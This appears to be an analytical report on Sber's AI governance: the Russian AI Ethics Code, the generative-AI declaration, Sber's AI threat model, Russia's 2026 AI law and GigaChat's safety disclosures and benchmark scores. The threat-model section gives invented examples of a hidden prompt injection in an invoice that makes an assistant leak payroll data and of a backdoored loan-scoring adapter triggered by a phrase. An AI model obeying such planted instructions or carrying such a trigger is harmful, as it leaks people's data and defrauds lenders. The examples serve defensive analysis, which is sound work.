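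Foreign signatories were a small but growing share, starting at 27 of the 820, or about 3%. In October 2024 there were 42 among more than 850, according to the AI Alliance's *The signing ceremony of the AI Code of Ethics* (2024). In June 2025 another 33 joined from 22 countries, bringing the number to more than 80 among more than 900, or about 9%, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025). Neznamov saw this as a sign of global demand for ethical standards in AI. The Alliance's register of foreign signatories from that month includes Ethiopia's AI institute, the University of Lisbon's law school, a science park in Havana and several Belarusian state institutes, but none of the American or Chinese companies that build the leading models. It is better evidence of Russia's diplomatic reach than of the conduct of the world's main AI developers.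 By April 2026 the Code's website gave a total of 1,294 signatories.

The October 2025 register of Russian signatories, which lists Sber first, includes Gazprom, Ozon and dozens of universities, as well as Volgograd's puppet theatre and planetarium. Some names appear twice. Sber's medical AI company, SberMedII, has its own entry, as does Belarus's Sber Bank on the foreign list. The numbering runs to 453 in the Russian register and 84 in the foreign one, which together is far below the announced total. The associations' members appear to account for most of the difference.

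The number of signatories reflects how many organisations are willing to sign the code and how hard the Alliance has worked to recruit them. A planetarium with a ticketing chatbot adds as much to the total as a bank that automates credit for a hundred million people. Better measures would be the number of signatories with an ethics officer, the number that have assessed the risks of at least one system, and the number of complaints that led to a change. The commission could collect all three with a short yearly questionnaire.

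### The case for soft law and the case against

Defenders of the Code point to how fast the technology is developing. Abramova, Milyaeva and colleagues (2021), in *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, argue that existing rules are inadequate for a new technology, but that laws passed before anyone has studied it properly may hold back progress. Soft law, meaning codes, guidelines and standards without legal force, can involve all the interested parties or deal with one narrow problem in one industry. Abramova sits on the commission, so she is not neutral, but the record supports her on speed. The drafters took about ten months from Putin's request to the signing, whereas Putin signed Russia's first framework law on large AI models only in July 2026 (ComNews, *Лоббизм в США vs закон в России*, 2026). In the years between, the commission and its working groups produced guidance on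 self-driving cars, recommender systems and digital replicas of people, and a separate code for medicine.

The Code also gives people who rarely work together a common set of terms. A hospital, a software company and a judge who all refer to clause 3.1 at least know that they are discussing human supervision. These shared terms have some value even if nobody enforces the clause, because lawmakers tend to borrow wording that an industry already uses. At the mass signing in 2024, Senator Irina Rukavishnikova predicted that the Code's norms might become the basis of federal laws. So far this has happened only in part. In October 2026 officials and companies were still debating whether high-risk systems need registration and an audit, according to Vedomosti's *Объединения и институты развития, формирующие правила игры* (2026). The outside assessment that the Code mildly encourages was therefore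 not yet a general requirement.

Companies also have reason to like soft law because it may keep stricter rules away. Vyacheslav Nikolaev, the head of MTS, told the signing forum that business should restrain itself without waiting for binding regulation. The Alliance's guide lists the chance to communicate a company's position to the state as one of the benefits of joining. That benefit is larger for Sber than for most companies, because Sber helped write the Code and its employees help run the commission.

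At the same forum, Alexander Tormasov, then rector of Innopolis University, proposed a standard that the Code does not meet. He said that anyone who calls a technology ethical should supply tests that it passes. His example was a loan algorithm whose approvals do not depend on sex or nationality. He wanted different people to write the tests, run them, keep them up to date and check the results against ethical norms, and a special commission to judge which results are acceptable. Tormasov was not attacking the Code, which his university had signed, and he later joined one of its working groups. But under the Code, signatories assess themselves, and the group that is supposed to check them writes the criteria, applies them and includes signatories' employees.

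The objection about penalties came from Christian Bartholin, who chaired the Council of Europe's committee on AI. He warned the forum that the social consequences could be extremely destructive without a system of responsibility, and he argued for binding international rules. His committee had asked 260 officials, business people and researchers about AI, and most wanted stricter state regulation because they thought recommendations were not solving practical problems. They mentioned in particular that organisations should have to prove the algorithms they deploy are safe, and that people should have a right to have a human review an algorithm's decisions. The Code contains neither requirement, so customers can't use it to demand that a human review a refusal by Sber's AI.

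## 2023 to 2026: Sber on generative AI, security threats and regulation

The 2021 AI Ethics Code covered AI in general and was written before Sber had a chatbot. When GigaChat appeared in 2023, Sber became responsible for a program that writes text at the public's request. Over the next three years, the AI Alliance issued recommendations for generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video on request), Sber published a catalogue of threats to AI systems, and parliament passed Russia's first law on large models.

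### The declaration of March 2024

The declaration on generative AI grew out of AI Journey, the annual Moscow conference where Sber shows its new models. At the 2023 conference, Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko called the Code the country's first tool of "soft regulation", and Vedyakhin praised the Alliance as one of the main places where companies in the market interact, according to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Journey* (2023). ITMO University reported that the declaration followed a series of presidential orders issued after the conference. The Alliance adopted the declaration on 13 March 2024.

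Like the Code, it is voluntary and covers only civilian uses. The Alliance's Russian text contains 14 recommendations for developers and nine for users. Developers should test a service thoroughly before launch, set up a system to monitor it, and act on the findings. They should also assemble experts from different fields to check whether its output meets moral norms and how well it resists hacking. The text does not specify which tests to run or what result would be bad enough to delay a launch, so a developer could claim to have followed the advice after very little testing.

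The checks on morals and hacking correspond to two of the meanings of *bezopasnost*, control of what a model says and protection of systems from attack. The text is much less specific about misuse. Developers should "take measures" to prevent it and remind users in the terms of service that they may not create information in order to cause harm. The text does not address the possibility that a model could give someone real help with a weapon, which a dangerous-capability evaluation would test.

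Much of the declaration concerns "incorrect information". Its advice to users gives the example of material that contradicts the law or generally accepted moral norms. A true statement could therefore count as incorrect if Russian law forbids it, and a developer who blocked it would be following the declaration.

The labelling terms leave nearly everything to the developer. The developer of an image generator such as Sber's Kandinsky may use visible or hidden labels, depending on what is expedient and technically possible, and only where labelling is reasonable and justified for that service. A developer that chooses hidden labels should publish a tool that detects them, so that a journalist, for example, could check where an image came from. This provision is useful, but it doesn't apply to developers who decide that labels are unnecessary.

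Outsiders can check a few of the recommendations in minutes. A developer should publish its terms of use, a link to the declaration, and an address or form for reporting bad output. It should also publish any problems it has found that matter to users.

Most of the advice assumes that the developer runs the service, so little of it applies to open weights such as those of GigaChat 4, which come without Sber's monitoring, terms of service or complaint form. The MIT licence does not contain the recommended reminder about harm. The drafters could hardly have had this case in mind in March 2024, when Sber kept its stronger models on its own servers, but the Alliance has not closed the gap since. It later drew up a *Declaration on responsible export of AI technologies and software based on them* with the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control. That declaration also fits open weights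 poorly, because a foreigner can download them without any exporter deciding to sell.

The drafters also told users to remember that generative AI is just one of the tools in their hands. That description fits a chatbot that answers one question at a time better than an agent that works alone for several hours and chooses its own steps, as Sber says GigaChat 4 can.

Vladimir Vasilyev, the rector of ITMO, defended the declaration by arguing that recommendations made in advance are better than bans after something has gone wrong. He thought its principles would let developers and users account for most of the risks they face at the start of their work with AI. This is plausible for a company adding a chatbot to its website, but Sber trains the models that others build on and faces risks that the declaration barely covers.

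The Alliance's English page, *Declaration on responsible use of generative AI*, gives a total of ten signatories, compared with well over a thousand for the Code. Few Russian organisations build generative models, so ten signatories could include most of the important ones. MTS AI, a subsidiary of the mobile operator, announced that it had signed along with other leading Russian AI companies. Sber is a founder of the Alliance, which issued the declaration, but membership does not by itself mean that Sber signed.

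### How Sber catalogues threats to AI

In April 2025 Sber published a threat model for AI, an organised list of what could go wrong with a system, how, and with what consequences. Security staff use such lists to design defences. The first version covered 70 threats to generative AI and to predictive AI (models that forecast something, such as whether a borrower will repay), from data preparation to the finished application, according to www1.ru's *Russia's First Cyber Threat Model for AI Systems Presented by Sberbank* (2025). The consequences it described concerned data privacy and integrity. Sber put the threat model on Kibrary, an open website about cybersecurity, where any company could use it.

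In slides from May 2025, A. M. Shoitov of the Ministry of Digital Development listed Sber's model beside a matrix of 61 threats and 141 remedies from the software company Gazinformservice. He also described a matrix for critical infrastructure and state information systems, which a research consortium was preparing to test in Tatarstan, Novosibirsk and Sakhalin. According to the Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026), the central bank, which regulates Sber, published its first document systematising the risks of AI adoption in June 2026, fourteen months after Sber's. Both consist of recommendations.

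Sber issued a new version of its threat model in July 2026, according to CNews's *Сбербанк открыл доступ к собственной обновленной модели угроз* (2026). The bank attributed the update to the spread of generative models, systems of several AI agents working together, retrieval (a model looks up documents before it answers) and adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for one job). The new version has 37 threats and 51 ways of carrying them out. Sber now counts threats and methods separately, and some of the 70 threats in the old version may have become methods, so the lower count doesn't mean that AI became safer.

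For each threat, Sber records the possible consequences, the parts of the system involved, the stage of the life cycle at which the threat arises and the properties of information it violates. In security work, these properties are usually confidentiality (only the right people can see the information), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (people can get it when they need it).

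Two invented entries show how such a record works. The first is the threat that an AI assistant leaks confidential data. An attacker sends a company an invoice with white text on a white background telling the reader to forward the latest payroll file to an outside address. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's invoices, it reads the hidden text and follows the instruction. The consequence is leaked salaries, and the violated property is confidentiality. The parts involved are the document store, the model and the email tool, and the stage is everyday operation. Another attacker might get the same file by asking the assistant a series of harmless-looking questions, which would be a second method for the same threat. Filling in the record helps engineers see where to put the defence. They can't easily teach the model to ignore every hidden instruction, but they can stop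 the email tool from writing to outside addresses.

The other entry concerns tampering with a model's behaviour. A bank downloads an adapter that somebody on the internet has trained to read loan applications. It works well, except that it gives a high score to any application containing a particular odd phrase, so the bank makes a series of loans to fraudsters. The attack violates integrity and involves the adapter and the lending system. It takes place during development, months before the first bad loan. Because no data leaks and no service stops, a team that watched only for leaks and outages would miss it. The defence is to check where adapters come from and test them on strange inputs before use.

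This way of sorting threats suits attacks on AI systems, and Sber presents the document as a cybersecurity model. It can also cover some harm that a system does without an attacker. An agent that wrongly deletes a customer's records damages the integrity and availability of information, whether or not anybody told it to. But if a chatbot explains to a novice how to make a poison, the bank's information remains secret, accurate and available, and the column for violated properties would be empty. Sber could still list injury to people among the consequences, but staff using this structure would have no particular reason to look for it. The same is true of a credit model that runs as designed and treats one group unfairly.

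### Other people's models as weapons

When Sber's managers talk about AI as a serious danger, they usually mean hackers who use it. Kuznetsov, the deputy chairman, predicted that attackers would use AI in 85% of the world's cyberattacks in 2026, TASS reported. Nobody can verify this figure because attackers don't disclose their methods. It also depends on whether a phishing email polished by a chatbot counts as an AI attack.

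Kuznetsov used stronger language in November 2026, at an AI Journey session on Anthropic's Mythos model. He called it a new cyberweapon, according to Lenta.ru's *На AI Journey рассказали о защите от киберугроз нового класса* (2026). Anthropic, an American developer, had restricted Mythos to selected organisations in April because of its ability to hack. Kuznetsov said that experts had confirmed break-ins to about 10,000 systems previously thought very reliable, and that they initially estimated the world had six to 18 months to learn to resist models of this class. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June by the research group Epoch AI, reached a more measured conclusion. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

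Kuznetsov said that a break-in takes up to 30 hours, while an organisation needs 20 days to approve and install an update, which is 16 times as long. Even if the defender learned of a flaw at the same moment as the attacker, the system would stay open for nearly 19 days after a 30-hour break-in. Halving the update time would still leave it eight times as long as the break-in. This supports his argument that defenders need AI as well. The bank's response is MARS, a system of several AI agents that attack the bank's own technology to find flaws and protect against them, which he described to Шафирко (2026), in *Сбер представил на AI Journey 2026 систему противодействия атакам ИИ*.

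The audience was less sure that their organisations could repel an attack by a Mythos-class model. When asked, 21% said yes, 24% partly, 20% no, and 35% did not know.

At the same session, Sergei Lebed, Sberbank's vice-president for cybersecurity, said that his team had found more than ten zero-day vulnerabilities in the previous month, meaning flaws that defenders have no fix for and that the products' developers may not know about. If the developers did not know, Sber had not yet told them. It may have had a good reason, such as a report still in preparation, but telling developers about a flaw sooner lets them protect users sooner.

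Lebed also said that all leading models now have defensive and offensive cyber abilities, and that open models, mainly Chinese ones, match Western offensive systems of the same class. Sber had released the weights of GigaChat 4 the day before. In Sber's own comparison, GigaChat 4 did as well on general tasks as the best of the Chinese models tested. If Lebed is right about those models, this raises the question of how good GigaChat 4 is at attacking networks, and whether Sber measured this before releasing the model.

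There is still a case for releasing such a model. Russian defenders can't get Mythos, and Lebed urged them to use whatever offensive models the country's professionals can access, because a security team that can't simulate an attack will learn about its weak points from real attackers. An open-weight Russian model would help these defenders, and if Chinese models of similar strength are already public, it would add little to what criminals have. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how the Russian and Chinese models compare in attacking ability, which scores for conversation and general tasks can't establish.

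### Sber and the law on large models

At a congress of the Association of Banks of Russia in May 2026, Elvira Nabiullina, the governor of the central bank, said that the main risk with AI was over-regulation. She wanted a law to provide general concepts and encourage Russian models. According to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026), she said that detailed restrictions based on risks that not everyone understands would bring everything "to a standstill". Andrei Kostin, the head of the state bank VTB, asked for the most liberal legislation possible because Russia lagged far behind the United States and China. Vladimir Verkhoshinsky of Alfa Bank said that regulation was not yet needed and was, professionally speaking, impossible.

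Interfax quoted nobody from Sber. Sber's managers made a different complaint about regulation in 2026, concerning cybersecurity rules. In June Kuznetsov told the St Petersburg economic forum that current rules could limit the exchange of information about attacks and so weaken the collective response, according to ABN 24's *Сбер: раскрытие данных о киберинцидентах важно для повышения устойчивости* (2026). Kuznetsov was speaking only of attacks, but the same reasoning would apply to accidents with AI. If one bank's agent pays the same invoice forty times, other banks would benefit from hearing about it.

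At AI Journey, Lebed said that the bank follows several dozen standards from different regulators, which amount to several thousand rules. He objected that none of them explains what to do when staff discover hundreds of new vulnerabilities every day across thousands of constantly changing servers. Nabiullina feared rules written too early, while Lebed was describing a problem for which nobody has written a rule. His evidence can support arguments for or against more detailed rules. Regulators wrote thousands of detailed rules without anticipating Mythos, so adding more detail might fail as well. But a company with no rule to follow must work out the answer alone, and smaller banks can't afford a team like Lebed's.

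The law that parliament passed that summer gave Nabiullina roughly what she had asked for. In March, the Ministry of Digital Development had published a bill on state regulation of AI that was expected to take effect in September 2027, but the bill that the government sent to the State Duma, the lower house, on 25 June was about supporting AI. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversaw it, said its main purpose was to add a basic definition of AI to Russian law and give priority to domestic technology, according to Kapranov and Samusenko's *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о поддержке нейросетей* (2026). The Duma passed it on 9 July. The bill left the bankers little to object to, though the timing doesn't show that they changed the government's mind.

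At first reading the bill defined a "large foundation model" as a program with at least a billion parameters that performs many different intellectual tasks at a human level or above and can serve as a basis for other software, according to the Moskva news agency's *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). Every GigaChat model with published weights is far above the parameter threshold, since the smallest, the Lightning models, have 10 billion. Parameter count is a poor guide to danger, because a small model trained to find software flaws could do more damage than a much larger one trained to write letters.

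The same bill promised state support for "sovereign" and "national" models, for the sake of technological independence and traditional Russian spiritual and moral values. Sber is an obvious candidate because it trains its own models, and the government that will distribute the support controls the bank. The bill also allowed other federal laws and presidential acts to set special terms for models used in fields including defence, policing, road safety and the fight against money laundering. The special terms could therefore one day apply to the systems banks use to screen payments.

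Kulikov and Kapranov (2026) explain in *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте* that Russia's law on large AI models is a framework of general concepts and principles, and that officials will decide later what AI systems may do, who is liable for the damage they cause and which ones to ban. Putin signed the law in July. According to the timetable in Izvestia's *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий* (2026), it took effect in September 2026, and some provisions will follow on 1 March 2027. As of December 2026, Russia does not yet have the detailed rules under the law.

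### The Alliance's ten-year study

The researchers whom the AI Alliance consulted in 2025 viewed regulation more favourably than the bankers did. The Alliance's *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта* (November 2025) forecasts AI research to about 2035. It lists regulation, public demand for ethics and trust, the supply of skilled people and the demand for economic efficiency as the outside factors that most affect the field. It argues that regulation forces developers to take account of safety, transparency and responsibility, and that public pressure on companies to work openly produces safer systems.

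The Alliance's team held 21 discussion sessions, ten in Russia and the rest abroad, from Shanghai to Havana, and interviewed 32 leading specialists. More than 270 scientists from 36 countries took part. The team used AI to analyse more than 60 hours of recordings, and two editors for each of ten subjects turned the results into chapters. The team formally selected its experts by their publications, requiring an h-index of at least 15 (at least 15 papers with 15 or more citations each) and recent papers at the top AI conferences or in highly rated journals. This is a sound way to find people who know how the technology works, but it is less good at finding people who study weapons, public health or how organisations fail, whose expertise is relevant to catastrophic risk.

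One of the ten subjects is safety, trust and explainability, and another is "elements of AGI". The safety chapter covers alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), explaining a model's decisions, secure development and operation, and protection against hackers who use AI. The AGI chapter covers reasoning, lifelong learning, combinations of different kinds of AI, AI in physical bodies, and models of the brain and mind. The editors arrange the subjects in a pyramid, with safety on the level below AGI as work that comes first. Their reasons are usefulness and trust. In their view, even a perfect model would remain a black box unfit for responsible use if nobody could explain or trust it.

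In their introduction, the editors mention enormous demands for computing power and energy, and "critically important" questions of safety. They list poor data, scarce computing power and the difficulty of controlling complex models as bottlenecks. They rightly treat control as something the field needs in order to advance, but this is a narrower concern than the fear that an uncontrolled system could do lasting harm. None of the 37 research topics in the study's plan has biological or chemical weapons as its heading, and the topic closest to loss of control is alignment.

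The chapter on architectures and algorithms lists the development of AI systems that can improve themselves "without constant human control" as a key factor behind the field's progress, alongside better training methods. It says this speeds up progress and gives no warning. Four years earlier, the Alliance had put a clause in its Code under the heading of controlling recursive self-improvement. The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, since a researcher can expect self-improving systems and also want the state to control them. But anyone who took the 2021 clause seriously would expect the Alliance's scientists to mention the danger when they describe the technology.

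It is hard to tell how much of this is Sber's view. Sber is a founder of the Alliance, and the first Russian session took place in June 2025 at an AI Journey event in St Petersburg. The rule on publications admitted company scientists as well as professors, so Sber's researchers could qualify, but most of its executives would not have. The sessions were also meant to bring out disputed opinions and then settle on a common one, which is a poor way to gauge concern about unlikely disasters. If three of thirty participants think that self-improving systems could escape control, the agreed summary will probably record the progress that the other twenty-seven expect.

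## 2025 and 2026: what Sber discloses about GigaChat's safety

A June 2025 paper by Sber's developers and the model cards for two later flagships, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra and GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, describe how the models were trained. The paper has a few sentences on safety and the cards have none, although some of the training methods could make a model safer.

### Training the model to behave

*GigaChat Family*, the June 2025 paper, reports that annotators scored GigaChat's training dialogues partly on safety and also picked the best of several models' answers. It doesn't define "safe" or explain which criterion takes priority when two conflict. For example, an accurate, clear guide to opening a neighbour's lock would do well on every criterion except safety.

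The team used about 250,000 items to train one of its open models in this way. General knowledge made up 34% of them, science and calls to outside software 16% each, text editing 12%, ordinary chats 10%, and books, code, business and translation the remaining 12%. The team lists no category for dangerous requests. Some may be among the chats, but the team gave even translation its own category, with only 1% of the items (about 2,500).

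The next stage is preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers to the same request. The team modified a common method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Let r₁ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the good answer, and r₂ the factor for the bad one. In its simplest form, standard DPO pushes r₁ / (r₁ + r₂) towards 1. Suppose a user asks for a phishing email and the good answer is a refusal. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and cuts that of the email to a quarter, the result is 2 / 2.25, or about 0.89. Leaving the refusal's probability unchanged and cutting the email's to an eighth gives 1 / 1.125, which is also about 0.89. In the second case, the model has learned to avoid one particular email and may write a different one.

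The GigaChat team noticed this weakness, though its concern was accuracy. It found that standard DPO widened the gap between good and bad answers without improving the good ones, which led to invented facts and instability. It therefore gave the good answer more weight. If the good answer counts double (my example; any weight above one has the same effect), r₁ is squared. The first outcome then scores 4 / 4.25, or 0.94, while the second stays at 0.89, so training favours the first, which makes the refusal more likely.

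According to the model card *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, the developers made that model's training pairs from its preview version's own answers, so that training corrected mistakes the model really made. This method would suit safety training well, because if the preview had explained how to forge a prescription, that explanation could become the bad answer in a pair. The developers don't say whether they used the method for this, and the word "unsafe" appears on the card only once, in a command-line option for running a benchmark. The failure they name is a model getting stuck in a loop, and their stricter quality checks concern the formatting of text, formulas and answers.

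The card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* has a heading "Alignment". Under it, the developers list the training stages and single out a new one, online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers during training and learns from their scores. They credit it with gains in following instructions and in "arenas", where a judge compares the answers of two models. In the 2025 paper, the team also wrote that it had aligned its models to give long and "aesthetically pleasing" replies. It listed this as a limitation because some users find such replies wordy. In these documents, alignment mostly means giving people answers they like. A model that follows instructions better will also follow harmful ones better, unless it has been trained to refuse them.

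### The filter stays on Sber's servers

*GigaChat Family* ends with a list of purposes the team does not want its research used for, including censorship, disinformation, infringing the right to access information, dehumanising people, and promoting harmful or discriminatory content. The only safeguard the team names against these uses is a "censorship filter" in the API through which customers use the models.

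The statement rules out censorship but also calls for a censorship filter. The name may be a clumsy translation. The Russian word for "obscene" is *netsenzurny*, literally "unfit to pass the censor", so the team may have meant a filter for swearing. But the team says the filter targets inappropriate content that could pose risks, which could include an insult, a recipe for explosives or a question about the president. The team does not list the blocked topics, say who chooses them or estimate how often the filter blocks harmless requests. Outside researchers have measured GigaChat's refusals on political questions, but Sber's paper and the two cards contain no refusal rate for any subject.

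Training changes a model's weights and therefore its replies. If a user asks for a letter that will trick a pensioner into revealing her bank card code, a well-trained model declines. A filter can block the request, or the letter if the model writes it. Sber could update a filter within hours of discovering a new kind of fraud, while retraining a large model takes much longer. But training may cover wordings that nobody thought to put in the filter.

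Sber had previously offered the paper's three open models through its own interface as well, so the same model could come with a filter for customers and without one for people who downloaded the weights. The MIT licence also doesn't require those people to avoid the uses that the ethical statement lists as unwanted.

Sber has also published versions of GigaChat that have had much less training to refuse requests. Along with GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, it released checkpoints saved during training and the base model, the version that developers then train to hold a conversation. It did the same with GigaChat 4, according to *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026). Base models let researchers study what each stage of training changes, and companies can adapt them to their own work. But someone who wants a model without refusals can also start from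 the base model and skip the work of removing them.

Some people lack the hardware to run GigaChat 4, which has 708 billion parameters. The developers' example set-up uses two servers with eight Nvidia H100 processors each. The smaller GigaChat 4 37B needs far less hardware, but Sber released it under a special licence instead of the MIT licence.

A third layer, between the training and the filter, is a set of written instructions that the model reads before every conversation. The GigaChat team included these instructions when it submitted GigaChat 3.1 Ultra to the Russian benchmark MERA on 26 March 2026. In MERA's entry, *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), they appear as a message from Sber that takes priority over anything a customer or user writes. Its one sentence on safety tells GigaChat to answer safely, in accordance with current Russian law, while trying to help the user. That sentence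 is hard to apply when an answer would be legal but dangerous, or illegal but harmless, and the message gives no examples of either case. Sber says that nobody can cancel the conditions the message sets, but because the weights are open, anyone running the model can edit or delete the message.

The same message ranks the user's instructions above results from outside software, which gives some protection against hidden commands. If GigaChat used a tool to fetch the invoice with hidden text described earlier, that text would rank below the employee's request. But the ranking applies only when instructions contradict each other, and a hidden order to forward the payroll file doesn't contradict a request to summarise the invoices.

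For users of Sber's own GigaChat service, these documents describe access and memory more than rules of conduct. In the 2025 version, anyone could chat with the web demo for free, within a message-length limit, and registration added features such as file processing. The instructions for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra also describe a long-term memory, a list of facts about the user in date order that the model may receive with each request. When a fact changes or the user deletes it, the record of the earlier fact stays in the list. Someone who mentions a diagnosis and later asks the assistant to forget it might therefore wrongly expect the record to be removed. The instructions cover what the model reads, but not how long Sber keeps the data or who else can see it.

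### What the ruHHH scores measure

In these documents, the only figures on GigaChat's honesty and harmlessness come from MERA. In its ruHHH task, the model reads a request and two answers and picks the better one. Each pair tests honesty, helpfulness or harmlessness. MERA reports scores as proportions, which match whole numbers of correct answers out of 61, 59 and 58 pairs, respectively, to three decimal places. The table converts the scores from *GigaChat Family*, the 2026 entry and MERA's *GigaChat Lite* (2024) into numbers of correct answers.

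| | Honest (of 61) | Helpful (of 59) | Harmless (of 58) | Total (of 178) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 43 (0.705) | 47 (0.797) | 55 (0.948) | 145 |
| GigaChat Lite, July 2024 | 44 (0.721) | 43 (0.729) | 47 (0.810) | 134 |
| Small open GigaChat, base | 35 (0.574) | 35 (0.593) | 32 (0.552) | 102 |
| The same after dialogue training | 42 (0.689) | 46 (0.780) | 44 (0.759) | 132 |
| Its successor, with DPO | 42 (0.689) | 49 (0.831) | 46 (0.793) | 137 |
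| GigaChat 2 MAX | 49 (0.803) | 49 (0.831) | 55 (0.948) | 153 |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, March 2026 | 50 (0.820) | 51 (0.864) | 54 (0.931) | 155 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 (0.820) | 51 (0.864) | 54 (0.931) | 155 |

GigaChat 2 MAX and people both scored 55 of 58 on harmlessness, and the model scored higher on honesty and helpfulness. Models may do better than people on honesty partly because they know more. For example, a judge has to know the correct date to notice that an answer contains a false one.

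The subsets are small, so one answer moves the harmlessness score by 1.7 points. The drop from 0.948 for GigaChat 2 MAX to 0.931 for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra is a difference of one answer. A result of 54 out of 58 is compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 97%. Mixtral-8x22B, an older open model from the French company Mistral, got 56, more than people did. Several models now score so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish between them.

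Larger differences are meaningful. The base version of the small open model got 32 of the 58 harmlessness pairs right, where guessing would give 29. Dialogue training raised this to 44, and the successor with preference training got 46. Most of the improvement in telling harmful answers from harmless ones therefore came with ordinary dialogue training, and people who download the base model get almost none of it. The team also reports a 7% gain in helpfulness for the successor, which amounts to three pairs.

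Picking the better answer shows that a model can recognise harmful text when a better alternative is next to it, which is useful for sorting training data or running a filter. It doesn't show what the model will write. For the MERA run, the team told GigaChat to output only the letter or number of its choice, without explaining or apologising. A refusal normally consists of an apology and an explanation, so the test can't measure whether GigaChat refuses harmful requests, the behaviour that matters most in a chatbot. An agent that works alone for several hours has to notice for itself that its next step would, say, delete somebody's only backup, without two finished answers to choose between.

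GigaChat 3.1 Ultra scored 0.879 on another MERA task, ruHateSpeech, which concerns hostile remarks about groups of people. The published results are consistent with 233 correct answers out of 265. Only seven of the questions concern migrants. GigaChat Lite answered three of them correctly in 2024 and GigaChat 3.1 Ultra answered six, so the rise from 43% to 86% reflects three more correct answers. On the 35 questions about men, the number of correct answers fell from 28 to 25.

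The ruEthics task compares a model's yes-or-no judgments of people's conduct with human judgments based on virtue, law, morality, justice and usefulness, using 15 correlations between −1 and 1. GigaChat Lite's correlations were all negative, from −0.35 to −0.20, so it tended to disagree with people. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra's ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. If people and the model each said yes half the time, a correlation of 0.5 would mean they agreed in 75 cases out of 100. The improvement is large, though a model that mixed up the digits for yes and no would also get negative correlations. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra ranked 65th on this task and 22nd on MERA overall.

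None of these three tasks affects a model's place on the leaderboard. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra's overall score of 0.712 is the plain average of its results on 15 other tasks, including arithmetic, logic, coding and school exams. The developers of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra reported only an overall MERA score on its card, 67.3 against 71.2 for its predecessor, so the card doesn't show whether the new model is better or worse at recognising harm.

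The people behind MERA and GigaChat also overlap. The AI Alliance, which Sber helped to found, hosts MERA. Alena Fenogenova, the first author of the 2024 MERA paper, supervised the research for the GigaChat paper and worked on its evaluation. Nikita Savushkin worked on both papers, and the conference version of *GigaChat Family* adds another MERA author, Artem Chervyakov. The GigaChat team ran the March 2026 test itself. This is no reason to think the scores are false. The team recorded the software version, settings and hardware, and anybody with enough processors can download the model and repeat the test. The overlap matters more for the choice of what to measure, since some of the people who decide which tests a Russian model should face also build one.

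### Hacking, biology and chemistry as skills

The GigaChat team tested its models' knowledge of cybersecurity with the CyberMetric question set. GigaChat 2 Pro scored 0.84 and GigaChat 2 MAX 0.832, behind the 0.883 of T-Lite, a rival Russian model. In its paper, the team wrote that its two models had the best scores on every other benchmark in the comparison, "slightly falling short" only on this one. It treated a higher score as better, as a bank's security staff would, and did not discuss how the same knowledge might help an attacker.

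CyberMetric tests knowledge, so it could not measure the hazard anyway. A model can know what a phishing kit is without being able to break into a network. But a high score is a good reason to run a practical test on a mock network, and neither the paper nor the two cards includes one.

GigaChat 3.1 Ultra's developers say they improved the model partly by expanding its training data in several hard subjects, including biology, chemistry and medicine. This will help students and doctors, but the developers do not mention checking whether it also made the model more useful to someone trying to make a poison or spread a disease.

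Exam scores are a poor measure of this danger. In its MERA entry, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra answered 55% of the virology questions correctly in ruMMLU, a general knowledge test, and 95% in MaMuRAMu, a similar test. The first score suggests weak knowledge of virology, while the second suggests expertise. A trial with two groups of novices would measure the danger more directly.

### Tests and rules the documents leave out

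Sber's paper and the two cards contain no dangerous-capability evaluations and no red-teaming results. Sber researchers did something close to red teaming in *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025), which presents POLLUX, a Russian benchmark of 2,100 expert-written prompts. Thirty of the prompts, or 1.4%, try to elicit violence or other harmful behaviour, and judges score the answers for safety. GigaChat-Max's overall average on the benchmark was 1.464 out of 2, just below GPT-4o's 1.479.

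Thirty prompts are enough to catch a model that often gives harmful answers, but not to establish that a model rarely does. A model that fails one time in ten would pass all thirty about 4% of the time, and one that fails one time in twenty would do so about 21% of the time. The two cards give a POLLUX comparison or score, in which safety is a small part of a general mark for writing, reasoning and style. The prompts are also single requests, whereas a determined tester would rephrase a refused request, split it into innocent-looking pieces or pretend to be a doctor.

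Outsiders have tested GigaChat's knowledge. Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* describes a master's-level exam in which a commission at the Russian university gave the model a 4, or "good". GigaChat first answered 76.9% of 500 questions correctly in nine areas, including cybersecurity, and then faced eight examiners with doctorates. Skoltech's professors wrote the questions, and the examiners did not work for the GigaChat team. A similarly independent check of safety would be valuable, but neither the paper nor the cards names an outside body that tested GigaChat for harmful behaviour.

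The documents report no incidents, such as a customer getting dangerous medical advice or an agent deleting files, and the developers published no result that would have stopped a release. The nearest thing to a release criterion in *GigaChat Family* is the team's method for choosing among versions of a model saved during training. The team compares them on benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge, cybersecurity and following instructions, along with MERA, and relies on "heuristics based on specific needs". This method picks the best version available but can't establish that none of them is fit to publish.

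Sber may do more safety work than it publishes. Model cards are for engineers who want to install a model, and the 2025 conference paper had much to cover. The team was also more open than some Russian competitors, whose methods it criticised as opaque. Leaving out dangerous-capability tests was defensible for the models that Sber released for free in 2025. The better of the two small chat models solved 38% of the problems in HumanEval, a basic coding test, and the team acknowledged that its models lacked advanced reasoning.

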